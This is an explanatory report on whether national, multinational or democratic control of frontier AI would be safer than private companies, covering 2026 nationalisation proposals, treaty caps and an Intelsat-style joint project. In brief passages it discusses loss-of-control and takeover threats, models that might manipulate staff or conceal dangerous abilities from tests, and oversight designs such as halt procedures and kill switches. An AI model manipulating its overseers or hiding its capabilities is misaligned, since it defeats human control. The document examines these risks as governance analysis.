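# Would democratic or multinational control of advanced AI development be safer than private development?

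## Who could control AI development, and what counts as safer

A few private companies, mostly in the United States, build the most capable AI systems. Several of them openly aim to build machines that match or outdo people at most mental work. A serious mistake could harm people far beyond the company that made it, so some writers and politicians want elected governments, or several countries together, to own the work, run it or hold a veto over it. Opponents reply that governments have failings of their own, that a state with such machines could turn them on its citizens or frighten its rivals into a race, and that companies working under law are the smaller danger. Whether public control would be safer depends on the form it takes and which dangers one counts.

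### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable models of its time. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data. It produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Loss of control means an AI system acting against human wishes in a way people cannot stop or reverse.

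The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as Engadget reported in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), so the phrase in the name of an American agency or agreement doesn't indicate how capable the AI is. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, still used the term in its technical sense in November 2026 when he warned that people might lose control of a system a thousand times more capable than themselves, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

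### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

Companies build the frontier models, under a patchwork of laws. In mid-2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom found no frontier project under an international body and no publicly known one under a national government (*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025). No such project appears to have come to light since, though the evidence from late 2026 is indirect and would not reveal a secret state project. On 30 October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman was still calling for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. A week later, the US attorney general said that "American innovators" would continue to power development, according to Engadget. Washington relies on the firms to carry out its oversight. They have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want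 an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, as iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Even the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, reportedly draws on $2.4 billion of computing power pledged by private developers, though that figure comes from an opinion piece, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

### Four arrangements

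Proposals for changing this differ in who has ownership, who can forbid a training run, and who can release the finished model.

| Arrangement | Who owns the work | Who may forbid a training run | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private development under law | Shareholders | The company, and the government where the law allows | The company, unless a regulator refuses |
| Government-run project | One state, or contractors under its direction | That state's executive | The same executive |
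| Joint project | Several states, perhaps with companies | The members under a voting rule, or the leading member | The same members |
| Treaty limits | Companies or states, as before | Every signatory on its own territory, above an agreed cap | Each state under its own law, unless the treaty covers deployment |

*Private development under law* can mean anything from near-total freedom to a licence for every large model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a state could move along that range. Companies would at first only notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, as the operators of nuclear plants do, and eventually they might need approval before starting. A regulator could also demand more tests before a model's release or refuse permission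 to release it. Under the strictest rules, the state could therefore block both training and release without owning any part of the company. The rules would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, usually 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because regulators often can't tell what a model can do until it has been trained.

Bostrom calls the result a kind of dual veto, since the company can decline to build something and the government can forbid it. His own model, open global investment (OGI), keeps this structure, opens the shares to investors worldwide and has the host government pledge not to seize the company. Foreign shareholders would get profits and some votes, but in his illustration some shares carry one vote while others, which might go to founders, carry a thousand. He also suggests the possibility of data centres that run only while a set number of countries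 keep sending coded approvals, which would give foreign governments a veto that shares alone do not.

In a *government-run project*, one chain of command holds all three powers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines the American version, in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control. It might do so using the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. The same body then owns and oversees the developer, so any outside check has to come from the legislature, the courts or the voters.

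A *joint project* has to settle how its members decide. Belfield, who favours a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies, considers unanimity, one vote per state, and votes that grow with a member's contribution, as at the World Bank. Each could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he thinks it more likely that the United States would decide, while its allies would receive notice, give advice and keep the right to leave. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) starts from Intelsat, the international organisation founded to set up and own a global satellite communications network. Bostrom recounts that voting power in Intelsat depended on investment and use, but that a second chamber gave each country one vote. A "joint" project could therefore involve real power-sharing or leave one state in control.

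*Treaty limits* would not change who owns AI developers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, analyses a version in which the NATO states and China agree to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Progress would continue under the cap, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same computation. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that signatories cannot switch off one another's data centres, so the main penalty for cheating would be damage to a state's reputation. He recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. That organisation would hold much of the power over later training runs. In extraordinary circumstances a state could withdraw at four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre.

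Barnett and Scher (2025) go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want states to build the means to halt frontier AI development worldwide and, at some point, to halt it until researchers can justify resuming.

The arrangements can be combined. Bostrom points out that a joint project would become the world's only AGI project only if the capable states also agreed by treaty to give up their own. Owning part of a company also doesn't always bring control over it, and for safety, the power to stop a training run matters more than ownership. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies and security vetoes, and cites reported talks about a 5 percent government stake in OpenAI. Kalash wants such stakes to carry few votes or none, which would give the public money but no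 say over training. A "golden share", one of the proposals Kim describes in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, would instead give the government a veto when public safety is at risk, even if it owned little of the company.

### Two senses of "democratic"

People in the AI industry use "democratising AI" to mean at least four things, according to *Democratising AI* by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues: wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider sharing of the profits, and wider influence over decisions about it. The first three are forms of access, and they can conflict with the fourth because the public, given the choice, might vote to restrict access to a dangerous model. Only the fourth affects who controls development, and it comes in two forms.

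One option is control by an elected government. Voters choose representatives, who pass laws, fund agencies and answer for the results at the next election. These institutions already exist, but Seger and colleagues note that this kind of control can get stuck in existing political disputes and applies only to decisions made inside democratic countries.

The other is direct decision-making by citizens, through a referendum or a citizens' assembly. Organisers choose an assembly's members by lot so that the group mirrors the population in traits such as age, region and education. The members hear evidence, deliberate, and then recommend or decide. Choosing by lot avoids the weakness of open consultations, whose participants choose themselves. Assemblies can also cross borders, and Meta has run a near-global process of this kind. But an assembly's conclusions bind a developer only if whoever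 holds the veto has agreed to follow them. People also disagree about how much majorities should be able to decide. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, defends public control over catastrophic risks but objects to using "democratic" to mean that a majority may impose its values on everyone else.

A government-run project in a democracy can fail on both counts. Only a few congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman did not know about it while he was vice president.

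A multinational body can also fail to be democratic in several ways. Its members may include states without free elections, as they would under Finke's treaty. Its delegates usually answer to ministers at home, and voters cannot dismiss the body as a whole. Votes may be allocated by country, which gives a citizen of a small state far more weight than a citizen of a large one, or by financial contribution. In the version Belfield considers most likely, the US government has the final say, although citizens of allied countries did not elect it. These features do not make such a body unsafe, but they do mean that "multinational" and "democratic" are separate claims that need separate evidence.

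Bostrom also objects that a national project would exclude most of humanity. The United States, for example, has only about 4.2 percent of the world's people. He measures the inequality of influence with a Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of people share all the influence equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*, or about 0.96 for an American project. For worldwide share ownership he estimates 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. The gap is narrow, the second figure is a rough estimate, and the comparison treats a rich investor's thousand votes as the same kind of influence as a citizen's one. By the same formula, a joint project would score below 0.90 if its members contained more than a tenth of humanity and shared influence equally, but an American-led project would not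 share influence equally.

### Four harms

An arrangement is safer if it lowers the overall chance of four harms:

- **Loss of control**, as defined above.
- **Misuse**: malicious or careless people cause a catastrophe with AI, for instance with a biological weapon. This includes theft of model weights, which puts a model in the hands of people whom its developer would have refused.
- **Seizure of power**: a person or small group uses AI to take decisive control, and nobody is left who can check them.
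- **War**: great powers fight over AI or with it, perhaps because one attacks another's project to stop it.

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use almost the same list, but their last category is any lasting lock-in of harmful values or conditions, with global dictatorship as the main example. They compare today's light-touch regulation with an American national project that races to develop advanced AI. In their ratings, the national project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people can access the models, but raises the risks of war and lock-in from medium to high. The risk of losing control is high in both cases.

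Belfield ranks three kinds of project from best to worst and, like Barnett and Scher, puts the national one first for security and last for peacefulness. He disagrees with them on accidents, ranking a national project ahead of private companies and an allied project ahead of both. He uses "misuse" to mean abuse by the developer itself, including the erosion of democracy, which belongs under seizure of power in the list above. These ratings are the considered opinions of three people, and nobody has measured the risks.

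The ratings do show why a single harm cannot settle the matter. Suppose a country moves from arrangement A to arrangement B, with chances as follows. **All the numbers are invented.**

| Harm (invented figures) | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | 7% |
| Misuse | 3% | 3% |
| Seizure of power | 2% | 6% |
| War | 2% | 2% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 18% |

B cuts the risk of losing control by almost a third, or three percentage points, but it raises the other risks by four points, so its total risk is higher than A's. The totals assume that at most one of the harms occurs, so the chances can be added. If the harms are independent and more than one can happen, the totals are about 16.2 percent for A and 16.9 percent for B, and A is still safer.

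Someone could accept every figure in the table and still choose B, because loss of control might kill everyone, while people might one day overthrow a dictatorship. On these figures, B does less expected damage if a seizure of power is less than three quarters as bad as a loss of control, since 4 × 0.75 = 3. This judgement about how bad the outcomes are should be kept separate from the estimate of how likely they are.

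A comparison of risks must also use the same end point for each option. A treaty that delays superintelligence by ten years will look very safe over those ten years, even if the danger afterwards is the same as it would have been without the treaty. The delay lowers the total risk only if people use it to improve alignment, security or the institutions that will hold the veto.

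## The case for a project run by a national government

The argument for a government-run project starts with the fact that a company's shareholders can lose only what they have invested. If an AI accident does more damage than the company is worth, other people bear the rest, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on prevention.

Some invented figures show how large the gap could be. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, a catastrophe would do $50 trillion of damage, and a $20 billion safety measure would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The measure would save shareholders an expected $10 billion (1 percent of $1 trillion), so they would refuse it, even though it would save society $500 billion, 25 times its cost. In general, a company worth *V* will buy a measure that costs *c* and lowers the chance of catastrophe by *q* when *c* < *qV*,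 while society would want it whenever *c* < *qD*, where *D* is the total damage. Executives and engineers would suffer in a catastrophe too, which may make them more careful than the formula predicts, though competition pushes them to be less careful.

Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told CNBC that leading AI laboratories might eventually need nationalising if their risks and legal liabilities grew too large for companies to bear. *唯有AI國有化 才能承擔最後責任？* (2026), an opinion piece on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, took the idea seriously but noted that Karp had not fully explained the economic mechanism, and that liability law, insurance, safety standards and regulation also deal with externalities. The government in the example could simply order the company to buy the safety measure. A government may also ignore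 some of the damage if it falls abroad. The case for a government-run project therefore depends on the state having some advantage as a developer that it lacks as a regulator.

### What a state can do that a company cannot

The clearest advantage of a government project is that it can better afford to pause. A company that stops training for a year must still pay its staff and lenders while rivals take its customers. A government can keep funding an idle project for as long as the legislature agrees. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, adds that a single American project could set one set of conditions for pausing, without worrying that a less careful company would profit from the pause. Anthropic's safety policy at the time allowed the company to lower its safeguards if such a rival was outpacing it. Uniform rules for all companies would relieve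 some of this pressure, but each company would still lose money during a pause and have a reason to argue against it. Neither a national project nor uniform rules would remove competition from abroad, and a national project might even intensify it.

States are also better than companies at keeping secrets from other states. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help it may be impossible to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights. This is a strong argument for involving the security services, but a weaker one for government ownership, since the security services could help to guard a private data centre.

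A government project could also use secret intelligence about foreign AI work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that analysts could follow Chinese progress by tracking data centres' electricity use and chip smuggling. But bad intelligence can do harm. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them rush, and the project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore keep the analysts separate from the people building AGI, who might want to exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

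Finally, a government answers to voters. *Charting a New Course* (Leader, 2023) made this the main reason for a national agency to develop AGI, after a boardroom conflict at OpenAI had shown how little outsiders could see of the company's decisions. But voters cannot hold a government accountable for mistakes they never hear about, and a project that keeps its model weights secret to protect them from spies may keep much else secret too. Leader takes the Manhattan Project as one model but rejects its secrecy. This is possible in principle, because a government can publish its safety findings without publishing the weights. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and that the reports must be made public within 60 days, except for anything that would endanger national security.

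### How a cautious project would work

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised US AGI project less dangerous, and takes no position on whether there should be one. Most of the proposals concern who can stop the work.

Any member of the technical staff who feared an imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the staff member would have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, those teams would refer it to a board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis, but only through the same designated person, because the data centre would have no outside connection that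 could be used to shut it down.

The board would also control routine work. The technical team would have to present a structured argument that the next step was safe at four points: before initial training, after it, before staff used the model internally, and before the model gained access to new systems. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. A separate team would estimate the probability of each kind of disaster, so that the people managing the risks were not also assessing them.

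Congress would have to give this board legal power, and most American precedents have had less of it. The Manhattan Project's Interim Committee only gave advice. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants, can make recommendations that the Department of Energy must answer but may reject. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closest precedent because its rules bind the operators of nuclear power plants.

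The design depends on several demanding assumptions. Leaders who started the project to beat a rival would have to be willing to abandon that goal if the evidence weighed against it. Researchers would need tests that reveal dangerous abilities even when a model conceals them, and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the science is too immature for this. Until it improves, following the rules would delay AGI. Fear of a foreign rival might also lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe, just as competitive pressure made companies unreliable.

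A regulator could require many of the same things from companies, including safety arguments, audits and protection for whistleblowers. But it would depend more on what the companies chose to tell it, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as contractors working on site. That access, together with public funding during a pause, is the best argument that a government-run project would be safer.

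### The calls for nationalisation in 2026

The year's best-known advocates of nationalisation were Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund. In May, they argued in The Business Times that states should nationalise parts of the AI industry, as they have done with nuclear weapons and central banks. Khanna (2026) summarised their case in *Who should own AI?*, also in The Business Times, before rejecting it. They feared that malicious people could use AI to disrupt power grids and financial systems or to design a lethal pathogen, and they compared it to nuclear technology, which also has both peaceful and destructive uses. They also argued that a few firms' economic power would become political power, and that the public had paid for much of the research and produced the data. Baig's own list of reasons,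 in the notes to DBS's *Kopi Time E178*, a podcast episode about the article, adds AI's strategic importance and a "common imperative".

These arguments support different policies. If the public deserves a return on its research, a tax or a dividend could provide one without government involvement in training models. The fear of concentrated power supports taking control away from the firms, but giving that control to the state would make the state more powerful and could make a coup easier. Only the argument about catastrophic misuse bears directly on safety, and it applies only to the few models capable of causing a catastrophe.

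Ackerman was blunter in his October column, which called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs must not control. He attacked a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators would block a model's release only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make deaths below it lawful. His point about what outsiders can know is stronger. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and the public has no way to tell whether such forecasts are sincere, let alone correct. State ownership would help with this only if the government let outsiders inspect the project.

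When readers took the column for a bailout plan, Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He called the matter "a sovereignty question" and proposed using the Defense Production Act.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in March that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as Cassel reported in *Sam Altman wonders*. We can learn little from the remark, though people often quote it as a confession. Altman made it in a question session on X that he was holding to defend a new contract with the Pentagon, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. He also stressed a close partnership between governments and AI companies, which the contract offered. Karp predicted nationalisation that month, but his reasons had little to do with safety either. He thought companies would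 provoke it by taking away office jobs and antagonising the military, as Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* recounts.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if they fail financially. Congress would oversee the research, as it does at the national laboratories, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. The new agencies would stop trying to replace people with AGI, which Schneier and Sanders consider fanciful, and would train fewer and smaller models. If AGI is possible after all, dropping that goal might improve safety more than public ownership would, as long as nobody else built AGI. However, staff who disliked civil-service pay could leave, and some might join a less scrupulous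 developer.

### Degrees of state ownership

Several arrangements fall between a purely private company and a national laboratory, and they differ greatly in how much say they give the government over safety.

| Step | What the government gains | Power over training and release |
|---|---|---|
| Small stake without votes | A share of the profits | None |
| Public computing power | Influence over firms that depend on it | It can refuse to host a dangerous run, but firms with their own data centres can go ahead |
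| Procurement | A say in the terms for models it buys | Little, unless the firm depends on its custom |
| Large voting stake and board seats | A say in company decisions | A veto, if it has enough votes or seats |
| Compelled contracts | First call on a firm's work, and perhaps on the supply of chips | Strong, if Congress and the courts accept it |
| Full ownership | The firm and its weights | Complete, within that country |

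One of Kalash's examples of the early steps is the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. Another is the small stake that India may take in Sarvam AI, one of the local developers it supplies with computing power. He wants such stakes to be held by a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, because a state that profits from a company may hesitate to investigate it. A small stake could therefore make the public less safe, by giving the government a reason to be lenient with the company and no power to stop it.

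Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. In June 2026 he introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). It would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would use the shares' votes to block harmful decisions, and Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down. The commission would also choose board members, with public safety as one of several goals alongside worker welfare and "financial solvency", according to the American Action Forum's critique of the bill, *An End to AI Competition*.

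Half the shares could give the commission a real veto, but the bill also creates a conflict of interest. A commissioner who voted to halt a profitable line of research might also reduce the fund's payments to every American. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and suggests paying out 5 percent a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person.

Another bill raises nationalisation as a possible response to superintelligence. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki. In June 2026 LegisLetter, a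 site that tracks legislation, still showed no progress since the bill went to a committee on the day it was introduced.

The Defense Production Act could give the executive control without new legislation. It lets the president compel companies to accept contracts and direct the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that the government could use it to claim the computers that frontier training needs, which would in effect ban such training outside its own project. Ackerman proposes using the act, but it would not achieve the confiscation he wants, because shareholders would still own the companies. Lawyers also dispute whether the act reaches this far without approval from Congress or the courts. Compulsion does not always favour caution, either. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to use the act to impose its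 own terms for military use.

### The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project

The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024 it urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse), rather than one with a preventive purpose.

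That mandate undermines the best argument for public control, which is that a state can afford to stop. Officials told to arrive first would have to explain each delay as a failure. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the United States to stay ahead of authoritarian states, but would have the project keep open the option of giving up the race and negotiating, and develop ways to verify a treaty from the start. A programme like the Commission's might protect its model weights better than a company does. But Congress would have to write a duty to stop into the programme's founding law to make loss of control less likely as well.

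### Whether a state can still fence off AI

Khanna thinks the nuclear comparison fails because governments can guard uranium and inspect the plants that enrich it, whereas AI consists of code and know-how. Thousands of researchers already have that know-how, and anyone can download capable Chinese models. On this view, nationalising a few American companies would come too late.

A government project would do little about misuse of models that are already public. Schneier and Sanders observe that people can run large open models on private servers and smaller ones on a laptop. Changing OpenAI's ownership would not take those copies back.

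Training the next frontier model, however, takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and a government can find those on its own territory and take control of them. Khanna concedes that the nuclear comparison has some force for frontier models, and that the state must "hold the keys" to the few systems capable of a disaster. His remaining objection is that public laboratories would probably produce slower and less capable AI. That is an economic cost, but it may be an advantage for someone worried about loss of control, provided other developers slow down too.

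The government would have to keep extending its controls as training methods improved. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take an eighth of that in three years, and the government would have to control much smaller data centres to keep it out of private hands.

A national government's control over developers would also end at its border. Schneier and Sanders put open and Chinese developers only a few months behind the leading companies. If the gap were six months and an American project paused for a year, foreign developers who kept up their pace would catch up after six months. Limits on chip exports might widen the gap, and some followers might slow down without a leader to copy. Even so, a country acting alone could probably gain only months for extra safety work, and a longer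 pause would need the agreement of other governments.

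## The case for a joint project of several democracies

If the countries that supply most of the chips, money and researchers for frontier AI ran a single project, fewer capable rivals would remain outside it and a pause could last longer. The philosopher Will MacAskill makes a detailed case for this in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for the research organisation Forethought. He wants a coalition of democracies, including the United States, to build AGI and then superintelligence. His definition of AGI is stricter than the usual one because the system must also do people's work more cheaply than they do, at any level of expertise.

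MacAskill expects most of the benefit to come from the project having a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time, and from no single country controlling the result. He thinks the monopoly matters because there could be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. A developer with no close rival could stop for a few months at the most dangerous points and hold back some military uses.

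He thinks a pause would be more useful once AI systems can do research, because many more "researchers" could then work on safety. He adds, in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, that these systems need not be perfectly aligned. He thinks developers could control them or simply pay them if they are only about as capable as people.

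To get far enough ahead, the project MacAskill proposes would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in exchange for more control over the later stages. But the trade is worthwhile only if the governments then use their lead to slow down and no rival steals the weights. Otherwise, the project will have brought the danger closer with no benefit.

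### Comparison with the alternatives

MacAskill thinks a joint project would have more legitimacy than one run by the US alone, put more checks on any one country and be more likely to share the benefits. It might also have a longer lead, because several countries would pool their resources. But it would be more bureaucratic, so it might fall behind competitors or handle a dangerous system incompetently. It would also involve more people who could leak secrets.

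Compared with regulated companies, a joint project could reduce racing and improve security, but it would concentrate power and probably slow innovation. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than a coalition of democracies, but MacAskill considers it less feasible, and it might make concessions to authoritarian governments or be blocked in the Security Council. A coalition, however, would be more likely to leave out China, which could lead to a race or a war.

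Most of the safety argument for a joint project is therefore an argument against a US-only project. It is less clear whether a joint project would be safer than private companies, because it might lower the risk of losing control of AI while raising the risk that someone seizes power.

MacAskill is only tentatively in favour. He worries about how unusual the arrangement would be, about bad decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. In the newsletter version, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and more likely that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly, because a few months of breathing space would matter less, while the dangers of centralising development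 would remain. Forethought doesn't currently plan to pursue this line of research.

### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives another reason to care who runs the project. Suppose alignment works, so that AGI does what its developer intends. The project's governing board would probably have final say over what AGI is meant to do. If an intelligence explosion then turned AGI into superintelligence before anyone else caught up, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and prevent rival projects, which would in effect make it a world government. The board would decide whether to give that power back.

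Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how far one project can manage without outside suppliers. A company is the least likely developer to end up in this position, because its government could see what was happening and take over. But a takeover would produce a government project set up in haste and without foreign partners.

Corporate rules are a poor way to choose a board that might one day govern the world, because they would leave power with a chief executive or the largest shareholders. Forethought therefore prefers several democratic governments, so that if one turns authoritarian, the others can resist. It also wants the rules to be temporary and replaced once people have had time to think with AGI's help.

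The same argument also counts against a joint project. Although joint control makes it less likely that one leader would rule the world, it makes it more likely that the project as a whole could. Outsiders might restrain a single country by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. Forethought concedes that this would be harder against a coalition that had more military power and controlled the whole chip supply chain.

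Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion increases it only about tenfold. This is a strange measure of fairness, by which excluding more than 7 billion people is a small loss because the ratio is small. The point about feasibility is more persuasive, since the United States would have to give up far more power to a global democracy than to a coalition it led.

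### How "Intelsat for AGI" would work

MacAskill's design has nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because they are important to the chip industry. Taiwan, home of the indispensable chipmaker TSMC, would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei".

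The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. Forethought's draft treaty, however, would let a member train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The scheme would therefore need much the same verification as treaty limits.

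Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably stayed below the limit unless permitted to exceed it, and didn't attack members. They would receive some of the profits, restricted access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. These incentives might work well before AGI exists. Afterwards, non-members would need the promise about sovereignty most, but might have no way to enforce it.

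Two technical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. The first is to encrypt the model weights so that unlocking them requires two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing as one method. With nine founders, the project could choose a polynomial of degree five whose constant term is the secret key, and give each founder a different point on the curve. Any six founders could combine their points to recover the key, but five could learn nothing about it. However, running the model requires decrypted weights, so whoever controls the computers it runs on might copy them.

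The second safeguard is a kill switch in every data centre, which the leaders of all the founding countries could use. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. MacAskill admits that the US might not accept foreign kill switches. He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Allies could then weaken a project they no longer trusted, but they could not stop the US from continuing with its remaining chips.

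### Who would win the votes

Voting power would depend on share ownership. The United States would have 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would have 15 percent between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10 percent, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could buy some of these shares but could not vote.

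Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. In MacAskill's summary, major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five other founders, and any four of the others could block a decision.

The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the founders' vote and requires only two-thirds of the voting shares. This is a serious gap, because company-owned shares aren't counted.

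| Who votes | US share of the votes | Two-thirds without any ally? |
|---|---|---|
| Every share, with countries buying the whole 23% | 52/100 = 52% | No |
| Companies buy the whole 23% | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies buy the whole 23%, and the 10% for countries in good standing has no votes | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |

With 52 percent of the shares, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes if 22 percent of all shares carried no vote. If the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes, companies would have to buy 22 of the 23 points on sale for that to happen. If it doesn't, they would need to buy 12. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that the 10 percent carries no votes.

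The problem could also arise on the first day. The project would sell the 23 percent in stages, and unsold shares presumably have no votes. The United States would then start with at least 67.5 percent of the votes, enough under the draft treaty to decide alone when to deploy a model or release its weights, and to amend the treaty itself. The founders' vote in MacAskill's summary would prevent this, so the treaty would have to include it.

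Even with that correction, the list of major decisions does not include starting or pausing a training run. Members would agree by a two-thirds vote on a policy for scaling up models safely, but the US could decide anything the policy left open, unless an ally used a kill switch. The monopoly was mainly meant to allow a pause, and under these rules the US would often decide whether to pause.

MacAskill gives the United States this much power because he doubts it would join otherwise. In return for sharing some control, the country would get money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or start a rival project. He acknowledges many of these threats look very unlikely now, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power. He thinks American leaders probably won't expect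 an intelligence explosion, which makes the project less likely.

### The original Intelsat

The satellite organisation that inspired the plan grew out of the Cold War. In 1961 the United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T planned its own system, which would probably have served mainly rich countries. The government wanted one that also reached developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in 1962, and COMSAT, a privately owned corporation, was formed on 1 February 1963 to carry out the act (COMSAT, 1978). Telecommunications carriers held half its shares and the public held the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

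The interim international agreement followed quickly, with 15 signatories on 20 August 1964, including the Vatican (Satellite Today, *SSPI Timeline*, 2010). It took effect the same day (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

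Votes in Intelsat depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 percent at first and never less than 50.5 percent. The allies still had some influence, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members failed to agree within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

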